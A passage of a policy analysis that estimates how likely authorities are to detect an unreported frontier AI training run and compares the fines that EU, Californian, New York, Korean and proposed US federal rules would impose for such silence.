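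Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws a high, steady load, but so do refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines. The American energy statistics agency has identified 137 of these mines. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. They think most facilities of this size are detectable when nobody tries to hide them, but they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Rahman says nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre. His view is probably closer to the truth for a company in Europe or the United States, because it needs building permits and a grid connection.

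Even so, the authority needs to know what the chips in a data centre are doing, not just where the building is. Most of a large developer's data centres are already known, and a company could carry out an unreported run in one that appears on its own website.

Kimpson and colleagues propose to answer that question with a power meter on the building's supply cable. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with the same rhythm. Answering queries has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. The rhythm of a real run drifts as machines slow down or overheat, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They cut five minutes of readings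 into short overlapping pieces, measure the strength of each frequency in each piece, and find the strongest continuous path of frequencies across the pieces, with a penalty for sudden jumps.

In simulations where the operator hid nothing, this method found at least 96% of training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is too high for constant use, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and an innocent site would set off about three alarms. Combining the results over a day cut the false-alarm rate to about one site in 1,000. The best disguise found still escaped detection in 13% of simulated runs. In a test on a small language model, this disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same quality by about 93%.

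These are the best detection figures anyone has published for a whole building, but they come from a mathematical model of data centre power, not a real site. The researchers also built their own model of ordinary query traffic and have not checked it against measurements. A meter of this kind would have to be outside the operator's control, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the lapsed American scheme provides for one. It also detects a rhythm in power use, and other repetitive computing can produce a similar one. The larger difficulty for a reporting duty is that training is often legal without a report. The method suits a site that the operator has declared is used only to answer queries. At a site where a developer trains models all year, the rhythm is normal, and the authority would have to judge from its strength and duration whether one run had passed the threshold.

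### Audits, insiders and the finished model

An auditor can also compare the known number of chip-hours a developer has available with its logs, which should show how they were used. This works best on small companies. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would use about a quarter of the capacity of a developer with 100,000 H100s, leaving an obvious gap if it were missing from the logs. For a developer with a million H100s, the same run would use 2.6% of capacity, and a run of 10^25 operations only 0.26%, which idle time and broken machines could easily explain. Koopmanschap and Barten list stronger checks for declared runs, such as repeating part of the workload to see whether it gives the same result. These checks can reveal that a developer understated a run, but an auditor cannot repeat a run that the developer has not declared.

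Whatever the hardware looks like, researchers, engineers, data centre staff and finance officers would all see some part of a run of this size, and any of them could report it. The largest unknown in the estimate is how likely they are to do so. Suppose 200 people know enough to recognise the violation. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is about 87%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the calculation assumes the 200 decide independently, although colleagues share the same loyalties, confidentiality agreements and stock options. Many staff may also not know that the company failed to file a form.

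The clearest evidence may appear when the developer releases the model. A new system that matches the best in the world must have come from a large training run, and only a few companies could have done one. Until a few years ago, developers often published the figures for their training runs themselves. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* reports that OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how a model's abilities grow with computation. It recommends a return to that openness.

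Without published figures, an outsider can only estimate the computation roughly from the model's abilities. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of its previous level. A model that would have taken 10^26 operations two years ago might then take about 10^25 today. An authority could be confident that the most capable new models passed a threshold, but it could easily be wrong about a model near the threshold. Detection after release also comes too late to serve the purpose of a duty to report at the training stage, though the authority could still impose a fine.

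If the developer keeps the model for internal use, the authority doesn't have this evidence and must rely on insiders, an audit, or a cloud provider if there is one. A model used only internally in the developer's own data centre is therefore the hardest to detect, and in the EU the duty to notify may not apply to it.

### How often authorities catch cartels and corporate fraud

Economists have estimated detection rates for other offences that companies conceal, most often cartels. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, put the chance that American federal authorities would catch a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year at no more than 13% to 17%. They combined a statistical model of how conspiracies begin and end with data on how long conspiracies had lasted in a large sample of Justice Department cases. The lower the yearly risk of being caught, the longer the conspiracies in such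 a sample will tend to have lasted. The estimate is an upper limit because the sample contains only conspiracies that the authorities caught, and the others may have been better hidden.

Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied a similar method to the European Commission's cases and estimated that a cartel had about a 13% chance of being detected each year. Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and measuring the share of marked animals in later catches. Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, applied this method to companies and found that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of those that join cartels.

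*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to hire new auditors, and regulators and journalists looked at them with unusual suspicion. If they had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds found among them show how many go unnoticed elsewhere. The true share that comes to light may be even lower, since the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

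The chance of finding an unreported training run depends on both the annual detection rate and how long the violation stays discoverable. At the cartel rate of 13% to 17% a year, the chance of discovery is 3% to 5% during a 90-day run, but 34% to 43% if evidence remains available for three years. The longer period is more realistic, at least where the developer keeps its records, because a training run leaves lasting evidence: logs, invoices and the model itself.

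Some differences suggest that unreported training runs are harder to find than cartels or fraud. A cartel has customers who pay too much, and several member companies, any of which can confess in return for leniency. Fraud costs shareholders money, and they sue. A missing report has no victim who would notice, and only one company is involved. The estimates also describe authorities with decades of experience, whereas an AI regulator would be looking for its first case. Other differences suggest that training runs are easier to find. Thousands of companies could fix prices or falsify their accounts, while the American bureau expected at most 15 to exceed its reporting thresholds, so an authority could watch all of them closely. Two managers can fix a price in one conversation, but a frontier run involves a lot of equipment and many people. It is hard to say which differences matter more.

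### Companies that adapt after they are caught

A detection rate also applies only to a company's present methods, which it may change once it has been caught. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a working paper by Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) for America's National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models this as a repeated game. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a company decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and fines it, the company can stop, or it can pay to redesign the conduct into a new violation that the regulator must detect again. Fines have an upper limit. The game has three possible outcomes: the company complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it, or redesigns repeatedly.

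A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a violation earns the company $10 million a month, the fine is $30 million, and a redesign costs $10 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance of detecting the violation each month, the company can expect to earn $100 million over ten months before it is caught. That exceeds the $40 million cost of another redesign and fine, so the company redesigns every time. If the regulator doubles its chance to 20%, the company expects to earn $50 million and still redesigns. The regulator then handles about 2.4 cases a year instead of 1.2, but the company still does harm every month. The company gives up after the first fine only if the monthly chance of detection is above 25%, and it is deterred from starting only if that chance is above a third.

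Jin and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in their full model. Below it, extra monitoring can increase the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. They add that the threshold rises if the company can use AI to make redesigns cheaper. In the example, a redesign cost of $2 million would raise it from 25% to about 31%. They also show that when there are too few people to review the alarms, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. This is a practical worry for Seferis and Fist's method, which relies on inspecting many innocent jobs.

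The model only partly fits training runs. As in the model, each run is a new violation, and a developer that has been caught once can hide its next run differently. But the authority would then know which company to watch and could demand regular access to its records, so a second violation might be much easier to find. Because developers can change how they hide runs, a modest new monitoring power may raise the detection rate against today's methods but have little effect a year later.

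### A range for the chance of detection

The ranges below are judgements informed by the evidence above, not calculated results. They assume that a developer files no report of a training run just over 10^26 operations, that authorities have only their current powers, and that evidence stays available for about three years.

| Circumstances | Chance of detection | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
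| Own data centre, model used only internally | 5–40% | An insider |
| Rented computers, model used only internally | 15–60% | An insider or the cloud provider |
| Either, model later released | 50–95% | The model's abilities |

For a run in the developer's own data centre, the bottom of the range is close to the cartel detection rate applied to a single 90-day run, which would be right if the run could no longer be discovered once training ended. The top is slightly above the estimate for corporate fraud because there are so few suspects. Renting computers involves a second company whose staff and records could reveal the run, but that company has no duty to report it. Releasing the model makes it obvious that a large run took place, so the remaining doubt is mostly about its size. The overall range for a run that a developer keeps out of public view is 5% to 60%, which includes the 30%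 used in the worked example of how large a fine must be.

If the developer understates its computation, the chance of detection is probably lower in every row, because the run looks lawful to the authority. The chance is also lower near the European threshold of 10^25, where the run needs a tenth of the chips. New powers could raise the chance of detection considerably. With reports from cloud providers and independent power meters, an authority might find well over half of the runs at the sites it monitors, if the simulated results hold in real buildings.

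The range is wide mainly because detection in the hardest cases depends on what people do. Better sensors would reduce the uncertainty about what happens inside a known building, but nobody has data on how often employees of AI companies report this kind of violation, and a small difference in their willingness to report changes the estimate severalfold. How much effort an authority would make is just as uncertain. Fifteen companies are few enough to audit every year, and an authority that did so would have a very different chance of finding an unreported run from one that waited for a tip.

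## What AI laws and bills tie the fine to

With detection this uncertain, a legislature controls the fine more directly than any other part of the expected penalty. It has to choose a rate or a sum, and also a penalty base, which is the quantity used to measure the fine. Lawmakers have used four bases for frontier developers: the cost of the computation used in training, the company's revenue, a fixed sum per violation, and the number of days a violation lasts. The choice of base affects what an authority must prove about a training run it did not observe, and which companies the fine would hurt.

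The table shows the main laws and bills and their status in late 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Fine | Is silence about a run a violation? | Who enforces it | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Partly: a safety protocol was due before training | State Attorney General | Yes, or an imminent threat |
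| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force; fines since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the developer means to market the model | European Commission | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | No | State Attorney General | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Only failure to register | State Attorney General | No |
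| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | No | Ministry of Science and ICT | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill, in committee | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for failing to register; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Only failure to register | U.S. Attorney General, and state ones that opt in | No |
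| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Senate bill, in committee | At least $1 million a day | Indirectly: developers must join a testing programme | The penalty clause names nobody | No |

Only the European law makes failing to report a training run a violation in itself. The American laws and bills punish related omissions, such as failing to register as a developer or to publish a safety plan, so a company could comply with most of them without disclosing its next training run.

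### Compute cost

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's Attorney General, and be able to shut the model down. It did not have to announce the training run itself. The Attorney General could sue for up to "10 percent of the cost of the quantity of computing power used to train" the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later violation.

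The final text bases this cost on average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, not on what the developer paid. At an illustrative $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the 56 million chip-hours in a run of 10^26 operations cost $112 million. The maximum fine would be about $11 million for a first violation and $34 million after that. A developer that owned its chips and ran them for half the rental price would face the same maximum. A developer could rely on its own reasonable assessment of the cost when deciding whether a model was expensive enough for the law to cover it. The penalty clause contains no such allowance, so the court would have to determine the figure.

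The fine also applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The legislature narrowed the clause in August 2024, after Anthropic and other critics objected to penalties where nobody had been harmed. This condition made the fine almost useless against a failure to report. A developer that trained a model in secret and hurt nobody would have owed nothing under this clause, unless the Attorney General could show that the secret run was itself an imminent threat. The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction.

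The bill's fines for cloud companies had no such condition. The bill required a company operating a large computing cluster to identify any customer using enough computation to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and keep records for seven years. The fine was up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. These were small sums for a cloud provider, but the records would have been among the best evidence of a hidden training run on rented chips.

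Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was about which models to regulate, but it also applies to the fine. If training cost is a poor guide to danger, a fine proportional to that cost will not match the harm well.

Compute cost is still a sensible base for a developer that spends heavily and earns nothing. A laboratory with no customers that hid a $1 billion run would face a maximum fine of $100 million under the 10% rule, and a fraction of that under most of the alternatives. Spending on a run is also a rough guide to what the company expects to gain from it, and so to what it gains by not reporting it. A modest run can produce a valuable discovery, but revenue and fixed sums don't reflect the run at all.

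It is difficult to prove how large a hidden run was, and the run's size also determines whether the law applies. Suppose the authority estimates 1.5 × 10^26 operations and asks for a fine of 10% of $168 million. If the developer persuades the court that the true figure was 9 × 10^25, the fine falls to zero rather than by 40%, because the run was below the threshold.

A legislature could ease this problem by reversing the burden of proof, which SB 1047 did not do. A court could then assume that the developer used all its chips for the whole period unless its records showed otherwise. For a developer with 100,000 H100s and a 90-day run, that assumption gives a cost of $432 million instead of $112 million, so the developer would have a strong reason to keep and produce its logs.

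Market prices are easy to look up, but they change. If the chip rental price fell below about $1.78 an hour, a run at the threshold size would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not cover it. The bill also did not specify which chips to price. Because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, the fine for hiding a run of a given size would tend to fall every year. The percentages are also low. Even if a developer were certain to pay the fine, a 10% fine would raise the cost of a $112 million run to about $123 million.

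### Revenue

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act ties the maximum fine to turnover, the European term for revenue. The maximum is 3% of the provider's "annual total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year" or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission imposes the fine itself instead of suing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give the Article 52 notice, even if nobody suffered harm. It can also fine a provider for supplying misleading information, ignoring a request for documents, or refusing access to its model. If the Commission suspects an unreported training run, a provider that obstructs the inquiry risks the same maximum fine as one proven to have failed to give notice.

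Revenue is much easier to establish than the size of a hidden training run. Large companies publish audited accounts, and a company cannot reduce its revenue by deleting training logs. A fine set as a percentage of revenue also grows with the company, which partly solves the problem of delay. In EU competition law, the relevant year is normally the one before the decision, not the year of the violation. If courts read Article 101 of the AI Act the same way, a provider whose revenue grows 30% a year, from €1 billion to €2.2 billion during a three-year case, would face a maximum fine of €66 million instead of €30 million. That increase would cancel the effect of delay for a company that discounts future money at 30% a year.

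A fine tied to turnover is weak against a young company with little revenue. Because 3% of €500 million is €15 million, the maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million. An investor-funded laboratory that has spent billions on chips therefore faces the same maximum as a company a hundredth of its size. A large technology group, however, could face a maximum of several billion euros for the same omission, mostly because of revenue from advertising or retail. This second problem is less serious, because a large company can avoid the fine by sending the notice, and the Act requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate.

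There is also some doubt about whose revenue counts. Article 99 of the Act, which sets fines for other breaches, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that EU courts often extend to a whole corporate group. Article 101 refers only to the provider. A group that trained its models in a subsidiary with few sales could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counted. That argument might fail, because the Act also requires fines to be dissuasive, but clearer wording would have prevented it.

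American lawmakers instead use revenue to decide which companies owe the main duties. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a "large" developer as one that has both earned $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore spend $20 billion on training without having to register, although it would still have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report before releasing a model.

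A fine could also be based on the AI development expenditure used in the spending test, though none of these laws does this. The FRONTIER Act defines that expenditure broadly, to include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company treats them in its accounts. A fine of 3% of three years' spending would be at least $30 million for any large developer, even one with no customers. The authority would have to show only what the company spent in total, not what any single run cost. Private companies do not publish that total, and conglomerates could dispute how much of their spending belonged to AI, so it would be harder to establish than revenue but much easier than reconstructing a run whose logs are missing.

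### Fixed sums

In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's second attempt and a narrower bill than SB 1047. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, "in an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation". A developer violates the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to follow its own published safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the violation need not have caused harm.

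SB 53 does not require a developer to announce a training run. The nearest duty is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. A developer could plausibly omit a model still in training, since it may not yet be in use. SB 1047's fine could have been much larger, but California can impose SB 53's before anyone is hurt. That is probably an improvement for a reporting duty, since SB 1047's larger fine would rarely have applied.

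New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages give the same amounts for a training run costing $100 million, the minimum for a covered model under that bill. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amendments cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. They also brought the act closer to California's law and required large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

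Illinois's SB 315 also sets its fines as fixed sums. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 315, along with the California and New York laws, among the closely related state laws that the federal bill is meant to override.

South Korea has the smallest fines. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. The act requires developers of models above a computation threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations, to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. If a developer breaks that duty, the Ministry of Science and ICT first orders it to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won only if it ignores the order. At $2 per chip-hour, 30 million won would rent the 26,000 chips of a threshold-sized run for less than half an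 hour. Any influence the act has over a large developer must therefore come from the order itself or the publicity.

With a fixed sum, a company knows in advance what it could owe, and the authority does not have to prove the size of the training run or examine the company's accounts. Fixed sums also suit laws under which most violations are likely to be late or incomplete documents. California, New York and Illinois all enacted laws with fixed sums, while SB 1047 was vetoed. SB 1047 differed from those laws in many other ways, so its penalty base may have had little to do with the veto.

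A fine fixed in dollars deters a company less as the company grows. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that California counts as a large developer, and 0.02% for one ten times that size. Adjusting for inflation would help only a little. SB 1047 tied its cost thresholds to California's consumer price index, but consumer prices rise by a few percent a year, while a successful AI company's revenue can double in that time.

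A higher fine for repeat violations is a weaker deterrent when detection is rare. With the 9% sanction probability from the earlier example, a developer that hides two runs has a 0.8% chance of being sanctioned for both, if the two chances are independent. New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations would then seldom apply. It would apply more often if a single investigation uncovered both runs, or if the authority watched the developer closely after the first case.

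The fine also depends on how a court counts violations. A company that misses four quarterly summaries has arguably broken SB 53 four times and could owe $4 million, while one that never publishes a safety framework, perhaps for years, might owe $1 million because it has failed to do one thing. Lawmakers can avoid this odd result by fining companies for each day a violation continues.

### Daily fines

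Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules would owe up to $1 million per violation, even if no harm resulted, and "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation". The U.S. Attorney General could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. If both sued over the same violation, the state's case would wait for the federal one.

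Two other rates apply in special cases. A developer that defied an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce would owe up to $10 million a day. Such an order requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement would owe $10,000 a day. This is ten times New York's rate, but it amounts to only $900,000 for a 90-day run and $3.65 million for a year.

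The bill is ambiguous about whether that lower rate applies. Its $1 million penalty covers any violation of the section, which includes the registration rule. Prosecutors could therefore argue for the higher figure, the only one that the Office of Rep. Trahan lists in its summary of the section. Courts usually apply a specific rule over a general one, so $10,000 is more likely. An unregistered company would probably have broken other rules too, such as by not publishing a safety framework, and could owe $1 million a day for those.

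Registration would reveal little about training. The disclosure statement covers the company's name, address, owners and contact persons, and the developer renews it once a year. A new developer has 90 days to file after it first qualifies, which can happen when it starts its first frontier run, so it could finish a 90-day run before the statement was due. Once registered, a developer could start any number of further runs without telling the government.

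The bill provides another way to expose a hidden run by one of the largest developers. A company with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor and give it access to records, staff and systems. Refusing access, or leaving something important out of the follow-up report to the government, would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. Hiding a run from the assessor could therefore be a violation, even though starting one without telling the government would not be.

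The other daily fine is in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, the bill would cover anyone who starts a training run for an advanced AI system. Developers would have to join the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of training. Their duty would be to take part rather than to give notice of a run, but a developer that kept its run secret and stayed out of the programme would still be in violation.

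The bill before the U.S. Congress sets a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation", with no stated maximum. Every other sum in these laws and bills is either a maximum or a set amount. A minimum stops courts from reducing the fine to a token amount, but it also means that a developer that filed a week late by mistake would owe at least $7 million.

### Why a daily fine can correct for poor detection

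Unlike fines set on the other bases, a daily fine grows automatically when a violation is harder to find. Suppose a violation continues until the authority finds it, and the fine is $1 million a day. If the chance of discovery is 1 in 1,000 each day, the violation will last 1,000 days on average and the fine will average $1 billion. If the developer hides it badly and the daily chance is 1 in 100, it will last 100 days on average and the fine will average $100 million. A fixed fine has to include a multiplier for the chance of detection, so someone must estimate that chance in advance.

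This works fully only if the authority eventually finds the violation, and it corrects only for problems with detection. If the authority proves the violation and collects the fine in only 30% of the cases it discovers, a developer pays an average of $300,000 instead of $1 million for each day it fails to report.

The violation must also continue for as long as it stays hidden. If the duty covers only the training run, a court could decide that the violation ended when a 90-day run did, which would limit the fine to $90 million even if the authority took four years to discover the violation. The FRONTIER Act's registration rule partly avoids this because it also applies while the company operates the model. Lawmakers writing a duty to report a run would do better to state that the violation continues until the developer files the report.

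A federal statute of limitations also limits the fine, because the government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. With each day counting as a separate violation, days more than five years old would drop out of the total. At the annual detection rates estimated for cartels, 13% to 17%, the average time to discovery would be roughly five to seven years. Many hidden violations would therefore last at least five years, after which further concealment would not increase the fine. At $1 million a day, the five-year total would still be about $1.8 billion.

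A daily fine also changes a developer's decision after it has missed the deadline. Each week of silence adds $7 million, so a developer that made an honest mistake has a good reason to file as soon as it notices. A fixed fine doesn't have this effect, because a developer that is caught owes the same amount however long it waited.

The incentive to come forward weakens as the fine grows. A developer that comes forward after 300 days could owe $300 million. If it believes it has a 9% chance of paying $1 billion later, it would expect silence to cost only $90 million on average. Without a discount for late confession, a daily fine could give long-standing violators more reason to stay silent. The FRONTIER Act leaves room for such a discount because its main rates are maximums, but the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum would make one much harder to offer.

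The authority would also have to show when the duty to report arose, which may depend on when the developer planned the run or when the count of operations passed the threshold. This is a smaller task than calculating the cost of the whole run, and an error matters less. If the court sets the start date a month too late, the fine for a one-year violation falls by about 8%, while an error in the operation count can eliminate a compute-based fine.

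### The federal bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft already contained the penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, but applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. They introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill had five original cosponsors. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped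 for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote on a combined bill was possible in December.

By 1 December the bill's future had become less clear. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cited a *Politico* report that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

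The July text would stop states from enforcing their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. A federal fine would replace the California and New York maximums and could reach the same level in one to three days. Developers would face a higher maximum fine but fewer independent sets of rules, and it is uncertain whether federal officials would sue as readily as state ones. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, which would partly make up for the loss of state requirements.

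The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has moved even less. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 as the latest action. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill a year after that referral. If the current Congress doesn't pass S. 2938 and H.R. 9925 before it ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

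Other proposals could overtake these laws and bills. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a separate plan by Hawley to make companies liable for damage by AI agents that they had designed recklessly. Because this liability would arise only after damage occurred, it would do little to enforce a reporting duty. President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

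### The same hidden run under each formula

The maximum fine varies widely between these formulas, as the table shows for three hypothetical companies. Each company hides a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations that would cost $112 million at market prices. The authority discovers the run one year after it began, and the company has no earlier violations. Most of these laws do not punish hiding a run, but the fines are calculated as if they all did and as if the violation continued for the full year.

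| Formula | Laboratory with €20 million turnover | Company with €10 billion turnover | Group with €400 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute cost | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| 3% of turnover or €15 million | €15 million | €300 million | €12 billion |
| $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | $3.65 million | $3.65 million |
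| $1 million a day | $365 million | $365 million | $365 million |

The highest of these fines is 365 times the lowest for the laboratory and about 12,000 times the lowest for the group. The total from the $1 million daily fine is by far the largest fine for the laboratory, slightly more than the revenue-based fine for the middle company, and only about 3% of the revenue-based fine for the group. If the run were ten times larger, the compute-based fine would rise to $112 million and the other fines would stay the same. If the authority found the run after a month, the total from the $1 million daily fine would fall to about $30 million.

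No single base works well for all three companies, but a law can combine several. Article 101 already uses the higher of a percentage and a fixed sum. A law could do the same with better components, such as the higher of 3% of turnover and $1 million for each day the company fails to report. The laboratory would then face a fine of $365 million and the group €12 billion. The authority would not have to prove the cost of the run in either case, but it would still have to prove that the run passed the threshold. The laboratory might also be unable to pay.

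## The detection rate at which each fine would deter

A fine of $365 million may be ample or useless, depending on what the developer gains by hiding its run and how likely it is to pay. Rearranging the condition for deterrence, f > g/p, gives the lowest chance of payment at which a fine works:

$$p^{*} = \frac{g}{f}$$

Above this break-even rate, the developer is better off reporting. If the fine f is smaller than the gain g, no break-even rate exists, because the developer profits from not reporting even if it is certain to be fined.

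An invented developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue spends $500 million on computation for a 180-day training run and files no notice. All three figures are assumptions, but the first two are realistic for 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in April, more than triple the rate at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. Epoch multiplied 246 million H100 chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20, and got the same answer from the purchase price of the chips plus electricity. Both methods rely on a count of chip-hours that comes largely from xAI's vague public statements, so their agreement is only a limited check on the estimate.

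Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations, a figure it labels speculative. A run of that size is five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one, so the hypothetical developer could not plausibly claim to have miscounted.

### What silence could be worth

A company would save very little by skipping the paperwork. The American proposal implied about 330 hours of it a year for each company, which would cost $66,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

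The safety work that follows a notice costs more. The *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, estimated that the strictest obligations then under negotiation would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. If the investment is only the $500 million training run, that is between $350,000 and $6.7 million.

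But the final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for its released models. Final runs accounted for 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If the hypothetical developer's spending follows OpenAI's ratio, it has invested $5 billion, and compliance would cost between $3.5 million and $67 million. The Future Society had a reason to prefer low figures because it was arguing for stricter rules, although it called its assumptions very conservative. A developer that already does most of the required work would save much less by not complying.

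The value of secrecy is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu write that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost by skipping most of the experiments. A notice that gives the date and size of a run reveals little about what works, though the answers to an authority's follow-up questions might reveal more. According to the Federal Register notice, officials under the American scheme could not disclose those answers unless the President determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence, so a company's main risks would have been theft or a careless official.

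The cost of a leak depends on how long a lead lasts, and leads have become short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Competitors that let anyone download their models are further behind, by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Suppose seven weeks in first place bring the invented developer an extra $700 million in profit, and a leak would let a rival catch up one week sooner. The leak would then cost $100 million, and a 10% chance of it would cost $10 million on average. The $700 million and the 10% are guesses.

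Avoiding a delay could be worth far more to a developer than any of this. The chips for the invented run cost about $19 million a week, and switching them off saves little because most of the expense is building the data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A developer forced to wait could still use its chips for experiments or customers' queries, so $19 million a week is the most it would lose on hardware.

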